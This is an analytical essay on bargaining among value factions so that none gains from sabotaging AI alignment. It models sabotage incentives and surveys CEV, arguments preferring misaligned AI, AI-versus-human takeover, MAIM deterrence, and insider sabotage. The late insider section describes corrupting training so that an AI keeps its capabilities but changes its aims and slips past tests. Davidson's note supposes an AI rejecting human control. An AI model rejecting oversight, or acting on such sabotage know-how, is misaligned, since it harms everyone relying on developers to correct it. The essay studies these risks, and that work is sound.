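# Bargaining among groups with different values so that none gains by sabotaging AI alignment

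## Why does the choice of an AI's values give some groups a reason to resist?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people want them to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides this into the technical task of getting values or principles into a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative task of deciding which values or principles to put in. In one example of technical failure, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, and it went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. A similar failure in a far more powerful system could be a catastrophe for everyone, so people who agree on little else share an interest in preventing it.

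People disagree about religion, animals, liberty and much else, and whoever chooses the values of a very powerful AI also chooses which side of those disagreements it will help. A *value faction* is a set of people whose shared values would lead them to rank possible AI outcomes similarly. An *excluded group* is a value faction that expects the AI to give its values little or no weight. Some excluded groups might do better, by their own standards, if alignment failed, came late or never happened. Bargaining over AI values is the search for a deal that would make successful alignment the better outcome for these groups too.

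### How a perfectly aligned AI can still be bad for someone

An *alignment target* is the set of values, instructions or decision procedure that developers build an AI to serve. Gabriel's candidates include a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can easily conflict. An AI that took instructions literally could produce results the person didn't intend, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI that served a person's interests might refuse her instructions. Each candidate also leaves open whose instructions or interests count.

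*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022) describes a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and cannot please all five all the time. Even if the robot carries out the parents' wishes perfectly, the teenager may still have a complaint that better engineering would not resolve. Some readers objected that almost everyone shares many goals, such as saving a person who is dying of cancer. Miller replied that billions of people regard mortality as natural and good, and might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil. That probably overstates the resistance, since people who call death natural still go to the doctor. But the shared goals don't remove the conflict either, because two groups can agree on curing cancer and disagree about nearly everything a powerful AI does afterwards.

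The choice of target matters more when an AI's designers are more skilled. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg worries about bad outcomes that come from successfully hitting the wrong target, which he expects from a careful and clever design team because a clumsy one would miss. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he imagines an AI that knows perfectly what every person wants, represented as a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The AI rescales these functions so that all have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), adds them up, and pursues the outcome with the highest total. He then asks what type of person would gain disproportionate influence, and considers people with "spiky" utility functions, who care intensely about a few outcomes.

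A rule that rescales everyone's preferences to a variance of 1 can look even-handed and still give some people much more influence than others, even when the AI understands everyone's values correctly. Suppose all outcomes are equally likely. One person likes half of them and is indifferent among the rest, so after rescaling, the gap between her good and bad outcomes is 2. Another person likes only one outcome in ten thousand, so his gap is about 100. On whether that one outcome happens, he outweighs nearly fifty people like her.

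Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that we can solve the technical problem of alignment first and then load whatever values we like, because the methods may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, resembles moral theories that tell people to maximise some good. It is less obvious how to use it for rights that nobody may trade away. If the methods do favour some values, a group whose morality rests on rights could be disadvantaged before anyone has openly chosen the AI's values. Even if the simple thesis is true, a group excluded from that choice has grounds for concern, because technical success would benefit whoever makes it.

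### Four outcomes

From the standpoint of any one faction, the future of AI can go in four broad ways:

1. **AI aligned with one's own values.** The technical work succeeds and the target is one the faction would have picked.
2. **AI aligned with others' values.** The technical work succeeds just as well, for somebody else's target.
3. **Misaligned AI.** The technical work fails, and a powerful system pursues something that its builders did not intend.
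4. **No transformative AI.** Nobody builds AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, or nobody does so for a long time.

Whether an AI counts as the first or the second outcome depends on a group's values. An AI built to create as much happiness as possible is the first outcome for a utilitarian and the second for someone who thinks that honouring God matters more than happiness. Miller gives the extreme example of groups that advocate human extinction, who would call an AI "aligned" if it served that mission. For such a group, a misaligned AI that killed everyone might come close to the first outcome.

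Almost any group would most prefer AI aligned with its own values. Groups differ in how they rank the other three outcomes: AI aligned with others' values, misaligned AI, and no AI. A group that ranks AI aligned with others' values second may resent losing the contest over whose values the AI gets, but it would be even worse off if the project failed. A group has a reason to resist if it would rather have misaligned AI, or no AI, than AI aligned with its rivals' values. It can also have a reason if delaying a rival's project would give it a fair chance of getting AI aligned with its own values.

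People who lose an election also have to live under others' values, but only until the next election. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano gives a reason to think that the effects of losing the contest over an AI's values might last longer. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had a small or at least unpredictable effect on today's world. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that who holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may matter for a very long time. This is a forecast, and he doesn't address whether the outcome would be fair. If he is right, a group that expects to lose can't count on a later chance to win.

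### Opposition and sabotage

*Sabotage* means covert, illegal or coercive action meant to make alignment fail or stall. Examples include an engineer secretly corrupting a training run to spoil its safeguards, or a group threatening researchers until they abandon their safety work. Marching, lobbying, suing, voting, resigning and refusing to help are lawful opposition, however much they hinder a developer.

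Wanting AI slowed or stopped does not make someone a saboteur. A person may prefer no transformative AI because she fears it would be misaligned, and campaign for a pause to give alignment time to succeed. Even if she breaks the law by sitting down in front of a company's gates, she isn't trying to make alignment fail. Someone else may oppose the technology because of its effect on jobs or democratic control. Both may be mistaken, but a deal against sabotage doesn't need to prevent what they are doing.

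The distinction also limits what such a deal may ask for. It may ask a group to renounce sabotage, which nobody has a right to commit, but paying people to give up their right to protest would be buying their silence. Having a reason to commit sabotage also does not mean that a group plans to do so, since most people who could gain from a crime do not commit it.

### How much is enough?

Whether a group would accept AI that mostly serves others depends a good deal on how quickly extra resources lose value to it. A group with *satiable* values gains less and less from each added unit of resources, while a group with *linear* values gains equally from every unit.

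A hungry man offered forty sandwiches has satiable values if the first is worth a great deal to him, the third not much, and the tenth nothing at all. A volunteer who wants to feed as many hungry people as possible, and has a long queue outside, values the fortieth sandwich as much as the first, so the volunteer's values are linear, at least until the queue ends.

Factions can differ in how much they gain from extra resources, and so in how willing they are to gamble for them. Suppose a powerful AI could put a billion galaxies to use. One faction wants long, safe and comfortable lives for its members. Its satisfaction with *x* galaxies is *x*/(*x* + 0.001), which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1, so a single galaxy gives it 99.9% of everything it could ever want. Another faction wants as many happy beings as possible, so a single galaxy gives it only a billionth of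 what it could have had. The first faction would be foolish to trade one certain galaxy for a coin toss between all billion and none, because that would roughly halve its expected satisfaction. The second would gladly make the trade, because winning would give it a billion times as much.

Whether people's values are selfish or idealistic is separate from whether they are satiable (met with limited resources) or linear (each additional unit of resources matters as much as the last). An idealist who wants one forest or one language to survive needs very few resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a toy example in which individuals can fund either simulations of themselves or a good that everyone values, and each would rather keep funding the simulations while the others fund the common good. Someone who wants ever more copies of herself is selfish but hard to satisfy.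 Real factions presumably mix these kinds of values, in proportions nobody has measured.

### A target meant to prevent a fight

The worry that people might fight over an AI's target goes back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which contains one of the best-known proposals for such a target. Yudkowsky proposed that if builders could make a superintelligent AI do anything they chose, it should do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and reasoned better. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV.

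Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. His decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. A coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) system would do a much longer version of this exercise for all living people. It would estimate what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, had more of the character they wish they had, and had shared a longer history with everyone else. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't.

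Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might give way to a strong and clear preference of 10%, and less agreement would be needed to prevent something than to bring it about. These rules might reassure a minority, but Yudkowsky partly took them back in the same paper. He had come to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose is to work out what procedure people would want in its place. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the starting rules entirely, without a political compromise, and he made the rules about majorities and minorities optional. A small faction would therefore have no guarantee that things would turn out well for it, although he expected that they would.

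One of Yudkowsky's seven stated motivations for the proposal is to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic." He defends it with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build such an AI and humble enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They need advice he could accept from an enemy. Yudkowsky thinks they would end up telling him to extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and to include the whole world, because they could not get him to include only Islam. He concludes that the programmers should follow the same advice themselves.

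The argument works on people who already want to avoid a fight. Yudkowsky sets aside people who simply want to own the world and people too incautious to suspect that they are wrong, then asks whether the remaining projects would still have anything to fight over. He writes that he doesn't know. He guesses that they wouldn't know either, and that as long as they didn't, they could agree not to care.

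Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, develops the same idea. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Alice and Bob might likewise accept a procedure while disagreeing about its likely results, and this is easier before anyone has seen the results. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, she needs to give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn a reason to agree. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is then the "obvious Schelling point", the option people converge on because it stands out to all of them. Keeping the peace is part of this reasoning. One of the page's reasons for counting living humans but not sapient beings elsewhere in the universe is that the latter are not here to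 "protest and withdraw political support".

Alice would therefore have trouble persuading the others to favour her. But she might still reject an equal share if she could get more without persuading anyone, or could wreck the project if the others refused to give her more.

A reader's comment on the Arbital page says that equal weight for each living person is only one of many rules someone could defend, and that none stands out enough to settle the matter. If the purpose is to let people cooperate instead of fighting, the commenter writes, the natural approach would be to give each individual enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would instead massively reduce the influence of many people, including almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. With about eight billion people alive, an official who can block a project today would hold one eight-billionth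 of the say over what it does. The people who would lose most from equal weighting are largely those best placed to obstruct it.

The commenter also agrees that AI could make the world so rich that shares stop mattering to people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people care about what happens beyond their own lives, and those preferences compete because realising any of them takes resources. This is close to the difference between satiable and linear values, though some wishes about the wider world are satiable too, such as wanting to save one forest.

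A short reply points the commenter to two sections added to the page, but expresses doubt that they will satisfy the commenter. One section would give the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating everyone's values. The vote would protect some powerful people from an outcome they find horrible, but it wouldn't give them a larger share of an outcome they merely dislike. It also wouldn't help a group that contributed nothing and could still do damage.

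A group's *reservation share* is the smallest share of influence or resources at which it does at least as well by supporting alignment as by sabotaging it. The commenter's objection is then about whether an alignment target can give every group its reservation share, which equal weights were never designed to do.

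## When would an excluded group be better off if alignment failed?

Even a group that would rather see alignment fail than live with an AI that serves other people gains by sabotage only if the difference is large enough to justify the cost. Four quantities decide whether it is:

- *a* is the value the group puts on AI aligned with others' values.
- *m* is the value it puts on whatever follows successful sabotage.
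- *d* is the amount by which its sabotage would lower the chance that alignment succeeds.
- *c* is what sabotage costs the group, including the risk of prison, anything it would forfeit if caught, and its members' own moral objections.

The group measures outcomes on a scale where AI aligned with its own values is worth 1 and an empty world, with nothing the group cares about, is worth 0. An outcome is worth 0.5 if the group likes it exactly as much as a coin toss between those two. A world the group considers worse than an empty one has a negative value.

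### The sabotage condition

Suppose alignment has a chance *p* of succeeding if the group leaves it alone, and suppose failure is worth *m* however it comes about. Without sabotage, the group expects

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*

With sabotage, it expects

(*p* − *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* + *d*)*m* − *c*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *d*(*m* − *a*) − *c*. So the group gains from sabotage when *d*(*m* − *a*) is greater than *c*, and does at least as well by supporting alignment when *a* is at least *m* − *c*/*d*.

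Suppose failure is worth 0.5 to a group, and the group could lower the chance of success by ten percentage points (*d* = 0.1) but would lose 0.01 by trying. If AI aligned with others is worth 0.2 to it, sabotage brings 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03, three times that loss. If AI aligned with others is worth 0.4, sabotage brings 0.01 and the group is indifferent. Above 0.4, sabotage would leave the group worse off.

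The chance *p* no longer appears, so pessimism about alignment is not in itself a reason for sabotage. It matters only because *d* cannot exceed *p*. For example, sabotage cannot lower a 5% chance by ten percentage points.

The group's power to lower the chance of success matters more. If the same group could lower that chance by only one percentage point, *c*/*d* would be 1 and the group would support alignment even if *a* were as low as −0.5. If it could lower the chance by fifty points, it would need *a* to be at least 0.48. However powerful it became, it would never need *a* to be more than *m*, so a target that gave every group at least *m* would leave none of them with a reason for sabotage.

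### From value to share

A group's reservation share is the smallest share at which *a* reaches *m* − *c*/*d*. In the example, this is a share that the group values at 0.4, which may not be 40% of the total.

The reservation share is 40% for a group with linear values that gets nothing from the part of the future that others control. Most groups would get something from that part. Suppose a linear group would get 0.2 of the value of its best outcome even with no share, because the people in charge also like peace, music and medicine. A share *s* then gives it 0.2 + 0.8*s*, so it needs only 25%. If the overlap in values alone were worth 0.4, its reservation share would be zero. A group with satiable values, whose satisfaction with a share *s* is *s*/(*s* + 0.001), needs less than 0.07% even without any overlap.

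The same target can therefore give one group a reason for sabotage but not another, even though both have equal shares and equal means. Much also depends on *m*, which is an average over everything that might follow a failure.

### When failure means misaligned AI

Suppose a saboteur spoils the safeguards of a powerful system. There is a 90% chance that the developers notice nothing and release an AI that kills everyone, which is worth 0 to the saboteur's group. There is a 10% chance that they notice and start again, which is worth 0.5. Then *m* is 0.05, and any group that expects at least that much from other people's AI has no reason to attempt sabotage.

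Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, explain why the first of these outcomes would be bad for nearly everyone. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive work. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with unintended goals would have a reason to take control from humans, and could be capable of doing so. They also argue that most goals an AGI might have would be bad for humans, whether or not it sought power, because humans need very specific conditions to flourish. They compare the arrival of AGI to that of superintelligent aliens whose intentions we know nothing about. They claim only that the case is credible, and they accept that an AGI with limited goals, or one guided by a jumble of habits, might be less dangerous.

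Some people nevertheless argue that misaligned AI could be the lesser evil. They mostly do so by arguing that *a* is very low.

### Aligned AI and concentrated power

Friederich, whose argument Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine, starts from the definition of an *intent-aligned* AGI as one that tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. Because such an AGI would be far more capable than any human, it could give its operators more power than any existing technology does.

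Liberal democracy depends on rulers needing people who can refuse orders, such as soldiers told to fire or officials told to falsify a count. An intent-aligned AGI would obey a leader even if he ignored laws restricting who may use it and for what, and the people who would normally stop him would be much weaker than he was. Friederich thinks that good operators only postpone the trouble, because power may corrupt them and others will eventually replace them. If the chance of a permanent seizure of power were 1% a year, the cumulative chance over a century would be 63%. The danger from misalignment, by contrast, should mostly pass once people learn how to align these systems.

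If he is right, *a* is low for almost everyone, including people who share the operators' values today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how *a* could fall even if nobody seizes power. As AI replaces human labour and thought, voting and consumer choice may lose their influence over the state and the economy.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Friederich's conclusion does not follow from the concept of alignment alone. An AI that serves one set of people can harm everyone outside the set, but the set could include every being whose interests matter morally. They don't treat including everyone as a solution, since individuals would still have strong incentives to turn such an AI to their own purposes. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a method that makes a system follow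 its trainers' intentions also works for trainers with bad intentions.

The argument gives an excluded group good reason to care about what an AI is aligned to, but little reason to sabotage alignment. Friederich recommends that democracies which decide to build AGI make it independent of any operator's will, somewhat like a university or a constitutional court. An AI built to respect human rights and refuse a president's unlawful orders still has an alignment target, even though that target isn't the president's wishes. Building such an AI takes technical skill, which sabotage would damage. A partly successful saboteur might even produce what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the worst of both worlds, an AI obedient enough for someone to misuse but not reliable enough to prevent a takeover.

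### Futures worse than extinction

*The case against AI alignment*, a post by Andrew Sauer on the online forum LessWrong, takes a much darker view of other people. Sauer accepts that misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, but he still prefers it to aligned AI. He argues that a misaligned AI would kill people out of indifference, while an AI aligned with some human group might deliberately make that group's enemies suffer. If minds could run on computers, a victim's suffering would no longer end with the death of the body, and there could be trillions of victims. Sauer thinks that nearly everyone has somebody they would like to see suffer, or whose suffering they would overlook, and that an AI could make those attitudes permanent. He concludes that he would prefer "Clippy", a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

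In terms of the sabotage condition, *m* is about 0 and *a* is below 0. Suppose a human-controlled future is worth 0.5 if it goes reasonably well. If there is a 1% chance that it contains suffering on Sauer's scale, *a* falls below 0 only if that suffering is more than about fifty times as bad as the group's ideal future is good. If the chance is 50%, the suffering need only be more than half as bad as the ideal future is good. Much of the disagreement in the comments is about how likely such suffering is and how bad it would be.

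Several readers of the post think the probability is far too high. One says that only "a very, very small percentage" of ordinary people have become the worst kind of sadist. Another observes that people with evil purposes are not the ones working on alignment. Sauer replies that it doesn't take many sadists. Slave owners exploited people for profit, and the rest of society did not care enough to stop them, so anyone the AI leaves out of consideration could suffer the same fate. This seems to me the most serious part of the case, although it supports including the victims in the alignment target at least as well as it supports extinction. Another reader disputes the second number and denies that extreme suffering is worse than extinction at all, a disagreement that no experiment could settle.

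A different objection accepts Sauer's values but questions whether sabotage would serve them. Some commenters fear botched alignment most, such as an AI that was meant to make people smile and permanently stretches their faces into smiles. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, another forum essay, contains an argument that this is very unlikely, because tools precise enough to build a hell would nearly always be precise enough to build a utopia, and developers with cruder tools would get an AI with more or less random goals, which would kill everyone quickly. But the argument leaves a narrow range of skill in between where developers could build a hell by mistake, and an attack on a project close to success could conceivably push it into that range. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering therefore can't assume that sabotage would lead to a painless end.

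Sauer also considers whether a misaligned AI would create suffering minds because they were useful to it, but doubts that such minds would be useful. If Sauer is wrong about this, *m* could be negative too. Sauer's stated conclusion is to oppose measures that make alignment more likely, and the post contains no plan for sabotage.

### Takeover by humans or by AI

Both arguments lead to a comparison between humans holding power and an AI holding it. Davidson (2025) makes this comparison directly in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to take over the world.

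Davidson first compares humans and AIs on average. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson found the AI systems of the time kind, honest and open-minded compared with most people.

However, a human or AI that seized power would not be an average one. The human would be more likely than average to be callous or vengeful, and humans sometimes hurt each other for pleasure. An AI takeover would show that the AI's training had failed badly, but Davidson thinks it may have failed in only one respect. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it accept human control, and an AI might reject control while keeping fairly good values. Davidson also expects an AI to avoid some disastrous mistakes that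 a human ruler would make. But he worries that developers will increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. The resulting drives might lead an AI to fill the future with things of almost no value to anyone.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of the note disputed this. One pointed out that trained systems have often pursued goals very different from those their trainers wanted, and argued that extinction is much more likely under an AI, because almost no competent human wants it. Another wasn't reassured, because no human has ever had absolute power and a dictator who could replace people with more agreeable AIs might do so. The first commenter replied that most of what humans want beyond food and shelter involves other people, whether their love or their obedience, and that survivors of even a terrible regime might one day change it.

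That exchange contains the main general reply to anyone who would prefer misaligned AI. Other people's values usually overlap with one's own more than a misaligned AI's would. A Catholic, a Marxist and a libertarian may each dread a future run by one of the others, but all three want there to be people in it, and they agree on much of what makes a life go badly. A randomly chosen goal is very unlikely to include any of this. The reply is weaker if Davidson is right that AIs will care about things humans recognise. It is also weaker for a group with unusual or linear values, which might find a comfortable human future nearly as worthless as a world of paperclips.

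Even a reader who agrees with Davidson has little reason to sabotage alignment. He compares an AI takeover with a seizure of power by humans, which is only one possible result of successful alignment, and among the worst. A commenter argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails, and that an AI is more likely to keep some human values after a narrow failure than after a worse one. That raises *m* a little for someone who merely declines to help. It raises *m* less for a saboteur, because Davidson's hopes for AI rest on developers training it carefully to be good, and an attack on alignment might well ruin that training.

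### When failure means delay or a rival's turn

If sabotage sets a project back by ten years and nobody dies, the result may be AI aligned with a different group, or a long continuation of the present. Human values would then shape the outcome with or without the sabotage, so their overlap gives an excluded group much less reason to leave the project alone.

A religious minority might value the leading developer's AI at 0.1 and believe that a long delay would give it a 20% chance of AI aligned with its own values (worth 1), a 60% chance of another AI worth 0.1, and a 20% chance of no transformative AI, which it values at 0.4. Then *m* is 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.34. The delay might also let a careless competitor go first and kill everyone, but the chance of that would have to exceed about 70% to bring *m* below 0.1. Such a group could find sabotage attractive even if it doesn't want misaligned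 AI.

Rival states and companies can be in a similar position. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that neglect safety in order to finish first, and found that more enmity between them can increase the danger. Enmity is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. At 0.4, the example in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the rival's victory is 40% as bad as disaster, so if the team's own victory is worth 1 and disaster 0, the rival's is worth 0.6. Because enmity stops at 1, no team in the model prefers disaster to losing. Each team accepts some risk of disaster for everyone because it wants a better chance of winning.

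Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar analysis to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If AI stays under control, winning the race is worth 1 to a state and losing it is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. If AI is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. When *C* is high enough relative to the other quantities, pausing is in each state's own interest.

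Their model is about racing, but its scale also works for a state that is thinking of sabotaging the leader. Suppose the state is certain to lose if it does nothing. After successful sabotage it would have a 30% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing anyway, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. The value of successful sabotage, *m*, then depends on what losing and catastrophe are worth:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Value of losing (*a*) | Value of successful sabotage (*m*) |
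|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.15 |

In the first row, the state has a reason to sabotage alignment if it can do so easily enough. In the second, the winner leaves the state half the value of victory, which removes that reason. In the third, the state is simply more afraid of catastrophe. But fear alone may not be enough to deter sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

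People who are content with the world as it is might also place a high value on a world without transformative AI. It is hard to tell how many would prefer that to AI aligned with other people's values. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would welcome a delay, but "demonstrably safe and controllable" comes close to requiring that alignment succeed first.

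A group that wants delay can also campaign for it openly, so it has reason to choose sabotage only if sabotage is better than both lawful opposition and doing nothing. In the first example, where AI aligned with others was worth 0.2 to the group and failure 0.5, sabotage gave a net gain of 0.02. If a lawful campaign could lower the rival project's chance of success by eight percentage points, and running it used up 0.001 of the benefit, the group would gain 0.023, so campaigning would be the better choice.

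## Could excluded groups sabotage alignment, and would they carry out the threat?

A group with a reason to sabotage alignment may lack the means, and the means it needs depend on what it wants to achieve. Setting a fire can delay an AI project, but the company will soon find out. Secretly making an AI misaligned is much harder, because the developers must not discover the problem until it is too late to fix.

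### What rival states could do

A powerful state could probably delay almost any AI project. Companies train and run the most advanced systems in data centres that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

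A state could also steal a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could do this if it wanted to. Theft leaves the original project running but lets the thief catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives much the same verdict, even on the biggest laboratories, but notes some signs of improvement. These are brief judgements by outside commentators in August and September 2025, not the results of inspections, and security may have changed since. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also depends on the laboratories being vulnerable.

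That argument is a defense of a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. When one state is close to building superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to disable the project first, because they may not survive if the state loses control of the AI and may be dominated if it keeps control. The paper proposes turning this incentive into a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. Under MAIM, a rival would act before the dangerous AI existed, starting with covert disruption and moving to open attacks only if the other state refused to back down.

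States also fear an AI that nobody controls, so MAIM is not meant to make alignment fail. But disabling a project would also stall its alignment work, and many other excluded groups share states' fear of living under somebody else's AI.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the American research institute RAND, object that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and would lose little more if it were attacked. If an attack had a 50% chance of ending the programme, a state that carried on would still have a 50% chance of keeping it, while giving in would mean losing it for certain. The threat works only if the state would lose something besides the programme in an attack.

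Strategists distinguish *deterrence by denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which makes the other side regret it even if it succeeds. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. A state making the threat would therefore probably have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to start a war than sabotage alone.

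MIRI's doubts rest partly on past experience. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. MIRI admits this is a small sample, and players in a game may be braver than governments. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

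Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the kinds of research most likely to provoke an attack. If it also refuses all inspection, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence, but of a weaker claim, since the threat may slow a rival down without stopping it.

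The critics also ask how a state would know when to act. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months and be visible from outside. MIRI answers that automation increases gradually, so it may never be clear that a rival has just crossed the line. AI Frontiers suggests that China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American officials could mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers with a model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors. If each side knows that the other might misread it, each has some reason to strike first.

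Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. They also say that the dangers of bad intelligence come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a policy of attacking when in doubt makes each mistake more harmful.

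The critics seem right that sabotage couldn't prevent superintelligence, but they haven't shown that a state couldn't delay it, and MIRI expects that one could. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If the gap were still that size, a six-month delay to the American projects would remove their lead. A state with its own AI project might value that highly, but a religious minority with no project would gain little from six months and might need a delay of many years.

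Delaying a company's AI development may not lower the chance of alignment. The chance would fall if a more careless developer took the lead, or if the delayed company cut its safety work to catch up. But the delay could also give safety researchers more time. A state that sabotages a rival to gain ground might therefore make alignment more likely by accident, though it would be reckless to rely on that.

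Retaliation could do the state enormous harm. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 official US review of nuclear policy that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack.

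In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, other than export controls (legal limits on selling technology such as chips to a rival). Mazarr would probably answer that neither the American nor the Chinese government believed it was about to lose. He describes American officials as confident that they were ahead, and Chinese experts as expecting a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

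### Insiders and unnoticed failures

A group that wanted alignment to fail unnoticed might find one trusted employee of an AI company more useful than military force, because employees choose the training data, set the goals of training and test the results. A state might recruit or plant such a person, and AI Frontiers suggests this would be much easier in the West than in China. A small excluded group might already have a sympathiser inside the company. But few people who expect a company's AI to ruin everything they value go to work there, and those who do can oppose it lawfully.

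MIRI thinks developers would plausibly notice interference with a model's training, because they track its performance closely. They could then go back to a version from before the damage. In MIRI's view, the saboteur would at most have set back their progress somewhat.

This reasoning applies less well to values than to capability. If sabotage made an AI worse at mathematics, the developers' tests would probably reveal it. But an AI that was just as good at mathematics and had different aims could pass the same tests. The developers would have to test its aims separately, and nobody can yet be sure that such tests would catch every problem.

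Even so, a saboteur would need several things to go right. As an invented example, suppose an insider has a 20% chance of making a change without being stopped, a one-in-three chance that the change survives the rest of training and has the intended effect, and a 20% chance that nobody notices it before release. Multiplying these gives a little over a 1% chance of success. A well-placed insider might do much better, but one whose change is noticed before release has mostly caused a delay and may go to prison.

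An insider who succeeded in sabotaging alignment might get everyone killed, including his own group. If he could control the result precisely, he would presumably give the AI his group's values instead of random ones, which would be an attempt to take control of the future rather than to wreck alignment. Making alignment fail unnoticed therefore appeals mainly to the few groups that would prefer misaligned AI, or to people who have misjudged what would follow.

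### Organisations and movements

A wealthy foundation, company or church could lawfully oppose an AI project by hiring lobbyists, suing developers, paying for advertising or funding a competing laboratory. It might delay AI by years if it changed the law or turned the public against the project. It might also be able to bribe an insider, but if caught, it would risk its money, its leaders' freedom and its public support. An organisation with good lawful options usually has little to gain from a crime that could destroy it.

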